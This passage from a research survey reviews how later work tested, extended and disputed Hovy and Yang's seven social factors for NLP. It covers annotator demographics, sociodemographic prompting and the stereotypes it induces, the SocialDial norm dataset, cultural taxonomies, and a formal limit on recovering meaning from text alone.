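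Cai and Zafarani examined two of the divisions more closely, one favourable and one not, using two classifiers. The first kept a general-purpose text encoder fixed and combined its output with the attributes. The second retrained BERTweet, a language model for tweets, with the attributes placed before the text. As a control, they shuffled the attributes among annotators.

| Division of the data | Classifier | AUC, text only | AUC, shuffled attributes | AUC, real attributes |
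|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Fixed encoder | 64.73 | 64.54 | 66.01 |
| Favourable | Retrained BERTweet | 78.03 | 77.93 | 78.21 |
| Unfavourable | Fixed encoder | 92.26 | 91.91 | 92.25 |
| Unfavourable | Retrained BERTweet | 90.41 | 90.09 | 90.40 |

The best result was a gain of 1.28 points, and the shuffled control shows that it depended on the real attributes. But on the same data, retrained BERTweet scored 13 points higher than the fixed encoder without any information about the annotators, and adding their attributes then raised its score by only 0.18.

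Cai and Zafarani also built a model that uses attributes selectively:

final score = text score + α × demographic correction

The factor α is close to 0 when the text model's confidence is high and rises towards 1 as that confidence falls. With BERTweet, this method raised AUC by 0.32 points on the first collection and by 4.16 on a second one, of Reddit comments. Cai and Zafarani attribute the larger gains on the second collection to its few comments and frequent disagreements. But the same 262 annotators appeared in both its training and test data, so some of the 4.16 points may come from the model using attributes to identify individual annotators.

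### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Sociodemographic prompting means telling a language model to answer as a person with particular sociodemographic attributes. It needs no training data, so it appeals to researchers who want a range of opinions without having to recruit a diverse group of people. In their 2025 experiments, Orlikowski and colleagues found that it barely changed or slightly reduced the performance of Llama 3 8B, except on politeness, where it raised F1 by about 3 points.

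A prompt can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the group. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by giving GPT-4o and Claude placebo prompts with irrelevant details, such as a house number or a zodiac sign. Unlike earlier studies, it reported notable effects of gender, race and age in demographic prompts. Such effects are not necessarily improvements, because the answers may move away from those that members of the group give.

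Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, measured the direction of the change in 23 open-weight models, using the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness ratings from the 2025 collection. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings from a group of annotators. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions are identical. The score is lower when more probability would have to move between ratings to make the distributions match, and when it would have to move farther.

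Without any profile in the prompt, the models generally matched White, college-educated annotators best, and matched men and women about equally well. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. A gap of 0.089 equals moving more than a third of the probability one step along the five-point scale.

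Adding a profile brought base models closer to every group in the main comparison. In instruction-tuned models, the type people normally use, the average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Profiles moved these models closer to White annotators and men, and further from Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The drop was largest for offensiveness, where a model told to answer as a Black person scored 0.074 lower against Black annotators' ratings than with no profile. For Black women the drop was 0.087. The effects did not split perfectly between majority and minority groups, since profiles also helped with people who had only a high school education and hurt with those who had graduate degrees.

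Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles trigger stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the profile for Black annotators raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost average, yet the profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Politeness scores often improved, but mainly because the models had underrated politeness for everyone and most profiles happened to raise their ratings.

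Each text had only about six ratings, so one group's ratings of a text may come from just a few people. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their group comparisons with equal numbers of annotators and with a simpler measure, and found the same main pattern. The study included no closed models, and its largest model had 70 billion parameters. Larger models did not respond better to profiles.

### Data, privacy and metrics

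Hovy and Yang warned that data on social factors are scarce and sensitive, and that the field lacks good metrics. The later experiments ran into all three problems.

The five collections in the 2025 study shared only four attributes, and the one for sentiment contained only annotators over 50. Occhipinti and colleagues could combine at most two attributes in a profile, because narrower groups had too few members. Huang and Paul had no records of their writers' age or gender, so they used software to estimate both from profile photos. People who checked a sample of 100 users agreed with the software on gender in 88 per cent of cases, but agreed in only 68 per cent on whether the user was over 30.

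Attributes that can identify individual people are also a privacy risk. If a model can identify an annotator from four broad facts, a person may be able to as well, even in a dataset without names. Adding more attributes would describe people more fully but also make them easier to identify. Huang and Paul deleted the photos after use and shared only the inferred attributes, which keeps the writers' faces private but still leaves a profile of each writer.

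A single average score hid the most important finding in several of these studies. In the experiment by Hung and colleagues, the average rose for reasons unrelated to demographics. In instruction-tuned models, it barely changed while the models' match with Black annotators got worse. Testing on new people, shuffling attributes and reporting results separately for each group are more informative, and they take little extra work once the data exist.

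Most of this work covers only a small part of Hovy and Yang's list, the demographics of writers and annotators, and annotators are outside judges, not the people a message was meant for. Only Radfar and colleagues directly tested a relationship between two people. None of these experiments varied the social norms or the speaker's goal while keeping the text the same. Nearly all had models assign labels, although Hovy and Yang expected relations and context to matter most in dialogue and text generation. A direct test would give a chatbot the same message from a close friend and from a new manager, and ask the people concerned whether each reply was appropriate.

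## How other researchers used, extended and disputed the framework

Some researchers who cited Hovy and Yang took up factors that those experiments neglected, such as relationships and norms. Others cited the paper only in passing. *Sketching a Linguistically-Driven Reasoning Dialog Model for Social Talk* (Lưu, 2022) mentions it as a recent call for computer models to include social factors. Lưu's chatbot design divides casual conversation into matters of knowledge, power and emotion. That division comes from other scholars and does not use the seven factors.

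### SocialDial

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SocialDial*, put the list to real use. They built a collection of Chinese dialogues for training and testing systems that detect breaches of social norms. They combined Hovy and Yang's factors with politeness theory, which relates polite wording to the power and closeness between people, and wrote each norm as a rule:

IF factor a = k AND … AND factor i = t, THEN action

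The action either respects the norm or violates it. For example, a colleague who asks for something should add a polite phrase, but a family member may ask directly.

Ten Chinese graduate students wrote 1,563 dialogues, and ChatGPT generated another 4,870 from combinations of factors. Some combinations were odd, such as a son criticising his mother during a formal restaurant conversation about missing children. ChatGPT's dialogues were formal 88 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the students' dialogues.

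Zhan and colleagues changed the list of social factors when they turned it into labels. They split social relation into closeness (such as family, friend or stranger) and rank (such as chief and subordinate), and split context into formality, location and topic. Culture has no label, because every dialogue follows Chinese norms. Speaker and receiver remain only as a pair of roles, such as mother and son, so the labels don't record a particular speaker's dialect or personality. No label is called communicative goal, but the five kinds of norm (greeting, request, apology, persuasion and criticism) still cover it, since Zhan and colleagues describe them as intentions.

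The researchers then asked models to find the utterances that violated a norm in the students' dialogues. With no training examples, GPT-3 reached an F1 of 20.6, which rose to 45.5 when it was given the correct labels for closeness, rank, formality, location and topic. The same labels raised the F1 of a small Chinese model trained on the students' dialogues from 18.8 to 26.3. Both models are now old, so the scores do not indicate how well a current system would do. But the experiment tested information about relationships and settings in conversation, which the work on demographic attributes left out.

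The people who wrote the dialogues supplied these labels, but a chatbot would have to infer them. The labels may also have helped because the students tended to place violations in certain settings. Shuffling the labels, as Cai and Zafarani did with annotators' attributes, would have tested for this.

More training data helped the small model much more than labels did. When Zhan and colleagues added ChatGPT's dialogues to its training data, its score rose from 18.8 to 42.9 without any labels in the input. ChatGPT had written those dialogues from explicit combinations of social factors, which suggests that a taxonomy of such factors can still be useful for planning varied training data even if the finished system is never given it.

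### A taxonomy of culture

Hovy and Yang treat culture as one of seven social factors. In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) make it the overarching category and place most of the other factors within it. Their taxonomy has an ideational branch for shared ideas, such as values, knowledge and norms, and a linguistic branch for dialects and styles. Its social branch, which draws on Hovy and Yang, covers relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics.

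| Hovy and Yang's factor | Zhan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Kept only as a role | Becomes demographics; dialect moves to the linguistic branch |
| Receiver | Kept only as a role | No separate entry |
| Social relation | Split into closeness and rank | Kept |
| Context | Split into formality, location and topic | Kept, with gestures and historical events included |
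| Social norms | Become what the system must detect | Move to the ideational branch |
| Culture and ideology | Fixed as Chinese | Culture becomes the whole taxonomy; ideology has no entry |
| Communicative goal | Merged into the types of norm | Kept |

Liu and colleagues moved norms because anthropologists had long grouped them with beliefs and values. They also wanted finer categories than earlier NLP work offered. Their categories still overlap. For example, they put political views under demographics and values under ideas, although a person's political views depend partly on their values.

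Liu and colleagues used the taxonomy to survey research and find neglected topics, so its overlaps matter less here. They sorted 127 publications and allowed each to appear under several headings. Of those that supplied datasets or similar resources, 19 dealt with norms and morals, five with relationships and only three with communicative goals, which Hovy and Yang considered essential for text generation.

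### From social factors to social awareness

Hovy and Yang soon widened the framework themselves. Later in 2021, Yang, in *6 Questions for Socially Aware Language Technologies*, asked whether:

1. theory is still necessary when models learn from huge amounts of data;
2. benchmarks, or standard tests, are the right way to measure progress;
3. systems should learn passively from text or by experiencing the world;
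4. models and methods of evaluation need to change;
5. research on social language can protect privacy and still let others repeat it;
6. the field concentrates too much on English.

Yang answers that researchers need theory to define sarcasm, deception and other cases where people do not say what they mean. But they can also use data to correct it, since many theories came from speakers of a few European languages in a narrow social class. Yang also points out that the best reply may depend on the speaker and receiver. A test with one correct answer could therefore penalise an acceptable reply.

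The 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, whose authors also include David Jurgens and Barbara Plank, puts the seven factors inside a wider scheme called social awareness. The scheme has three layers:

- Social factors shape what language means. The seven are now examples, and the list is open to additions from psychology and sociology.
- Interaction covers what happens between people and a system, including trust, power and turn-taking.
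- Implication covers a system's effects on society, such as spreading stereotypes or displacing workers.

Yang and colleagues say that recognising social factors is not enough. A chatbot might identify a user's age and mood and still interrupt at the wrong moment. It might also handle every conversation well and still harm people who never use it, for instance by making misinformation easier to produce. The 2021 list covers neither problem well, so the two new layers are a substantial addition. They also add to the overlaps, because social norms now appear under both factors and interaction.

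The 2025 paper is more flexible about categories too. People often start with a crude stereotype of a stranger and revise it as they talk. Yang and colleagues want models to move in the same way from broad categories to a picture of the individual. This fits the finding that a model predicts annotators' labels better from their earlier labels than from their demographic group. The approach is risky if the model never gets past the stereotype.

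### Other accounts of social meaning

*On learning and representing social meaning in NLP* (Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve, 2021), which appeared at the same conference as Hovy and Yang's paper, starts from the choices people make between different ways of saying the same thing. For example, "I'm not coming, pal" and "I ain't comin, bruv" convey the same message but give different impressions of the speaker. Sociolinguists, who study language in society, call this extra information social meaning. NLP systems often lose it when they correct unusual spellings before processing a text.

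Social meaning also depends on who the listener thinks is talking, so a fixed table of what each form signals would fail. In experiments that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a speaker introduced as a professor sounded knowledgeable when saying "coming", but the same speaker sounded knowledgeable when saying "comin" if introduced as an experienced professional.

Nguyen and colleagues' approach conflicts with Hovy and Yang's seven factors over how to categorize people. They would rather let local social meanings emerge from data than assign people static attributes such as age group or nationality. Otherwise they mostly add to Hovy and Yang's work by explaining how wording conveys information about a speaker. They also agree that the surrounding text is not enough and that models need information about the social situation.

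Recent work supports their warning about spelling. Luxembourgish has an official spelling system, but schools hardly teach it, so people spell words in many ways. In *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on eight classification tasks. The models performed very differently on standard and non-standard spelling. Training them on both versions together improved their performance, without any labels describing the writers.

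Grieve, Bartl and colleagues propose a similar remedy in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024). They argue that every language model represents some variety of language, whether or not its developers know which. A variety is a population of texts defined by who produced them, in what situation and when. A model trained mostly on the writing of educated, middle-class white Americans represents their variety, even if its developers call it a model of English.

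Grieve and colleagues disagree with Hovy and Yang's diagnosis. If Grieve's group is right, language models learned a skewed sample of social life rather than pure information content, and the remedy is a training corpus that properly represents a society's dialects and situations. The group expects such a corpus to reduce both errors and stereotypes, because it would include what groups say about themselves as well as what others say about them. They also think the diversity of the data matters more than its quantity.

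Their case is mainly theoretical, and they concede that even a perfectly balanced corpus of English would still contain racism, because some English texts are racist. Developers could give more weight to some groups' texts, but they would then be choosing which values to encourage.

In practice, Grieve and colleagues disagree with Hovy and Yang less than it appears, because both approaches need information about the speaker and context. Grieve and colleagues use it to select training data, since developers can't balance a corpus without knowing who wrote the texts and in what settings. Hovy and Yang want models to take account of it. Even a model trained on a balanced corpus that includes how both friends and strangers talk may not be able to tell which of them wrote a particular message.

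Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, make a deeper objection to fixed factors. They hold that people create identity and culture through interaction, so neither is a stable property that a system can look up beforehand. Their example, from Mendoza-Denton's research, is an exchange between two Latina high school students in rival gangs. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia replies that Lupe's Spanish "ain't all that". Lupe uses Spanish to assert that she is Mexican, and Patricia disputes this. A system that labelled both girls "Latina" would miss the dispute.

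Zhou and colleagues also criticise projects that collect cultural facts from the internet, usually in the form "in this group, people believe this". When someone writes that people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", the text is evidence of what the writer thinks about Midwesterners, but only indirect evidence of how Midwesterners speak. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these projects mainly collect stereotypes. Hovy and Yang's claim about "please" in Arabic-speaking cultures has the same form.

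This conflicts directly with using culture as a fixed input, but less with the rest of the list, since Hovy and Yang accept that tone and style change with the situation. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 57 papers on culture in NLP from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36 per cent used nationality to stand for culture. In about 37 per cent, the researchers acknowledged that their own stand-in for culture was too limited.

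For the near future, Zhou and colleagues recommend localization, or adapting one application for a specified audience. A health chatbot, for example, may need to distinguish users by medical knowledge more than by nationality. Localization reintroduces categories of users, but developers choose them for a particular purpose and can test whether they help.

### Explicit modelling or learning from text

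These accounts do not settle whether developers must model social factors explicitly or can rely on large models to learn them from text. Yang and colleagues argue that large language models are not yet socially aware and that it is unclear whether they would become so without explicit modelling. They cite 2022 work by Anne Lauscher, Hovy and others suggesting that models represent social factors internally but do not seem to use them actively. They also cite poor results on turn-taking and recognising social signals.

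That evidence comes from 2022 to 2024, and the strongest models have improved greatly since, so it cannot show what models of late 2026 lack. Yang and colleagues' other argument depends less on when the models were tested. They say that a psychological test designed for people proves little about a language model, because the model may produce the right answer for a different reason. This is a fair warning about any single test, but they also propose comparing models' behaviour with people's in social science experiments. If behaviour can count as evidence of social awareness, consistent success across new and realistic situations should count in a model's favour.

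Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, offer a more specific proposal. An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it. They would also give it information about the author:

Pr(X | H) = ∏ᵢ Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, H)

Here X is the text, xᵢ is its i-th word and H is the human context, such as the author's personality, circumstances and earlier writing. They argue that without H, a model treats texts by many people as if one universal author had written them all.

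Soni and colleagues accept that larger models will get better at adopting a described persona, but they still see a structural gap because ordinary training does not connect documents by the same person. Some of them had earlier modified a model based on GPT-2 to use an author's previous posts. The change improved its text prediction and its performance on four tasks, including sentiment analysis and age estimation. This result supports giving a model personal context. It does not show that current models need a special design to use that context, since they are far more capable than GPT-2 and can read many of a user's earlier messages in a prompt.

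A formal argument from August 2026 helps to separate these two claims. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how often a listener could recover a speaker's meaning from the words alone. They begin with this identity:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance and C is the context, including any earlier conversation. H now stands for uncertainty. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who knows only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the context, and the second is the amount the context removes.

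If there are n possible meanings, the probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose that "It's getting late" has four equally likely meanings: please leave, hurry up, go to bed, or a plain remark about the time. The words leave two bits of uncertainty, and the formula gives a limit of 25 per cent, no better than guessing. If the situation always settles the meaning, a listener who knows the situation can be right every time. A larger model or more training data cannot raise the limit for the words alone.

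Cheng and Cotterell tested the theory on artificial languages, descriptions of colours and 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers can omit a pronoun when the context makes it clear, and they did so in about a fifth of the lines. Six models had to identify the pronoun from each line without the rest of the scene. The highest score theoretically possible was about 93 per cent. A rule that copied any visible pronoun and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85 per cent, and the models did little better. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell expect that leading models might come closer to the limit.

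The proof applies to a model that receives an utterance without its context. It does not rule out that a model can learn about social life from a corpus, because books and conversations often describe who is speaking, to whom and where. If a model has learned from such text how hosts hint, it can use that knowledge once someone tells it that Anna is the host. Cheng and Cotterell leave models with added context to future work. Their result therefore supports Hovy and Yang's claim that the message alone is not enough, but not the further claim that a system needs a separate component for each factor.

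The limit also varies from case to case. The words alone show that "Oh great, my flight is cancelled again" is sarcastic, but "Great presentation" may be sincere or sarcastic. This may explain why models did worse than people in some of the earlier tests of implied meaning that Cheng and Cotterell cite, but did well in others. They suggest that the models succeeded where the wording itself revealed the intention.

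Sometimes an instruction is enough, as when Havaldar and colleagues got older translation models to preserve politeness slightly more faithfully by asking for it. But an instruction works only if its writer knows what to include. A moderation system, for example, may need information about whether two users are friends, which the platform may have in its record of who follows whom. Developers have to supply such social factors deliberately, even if a general-purpose model can interpret them without further help.
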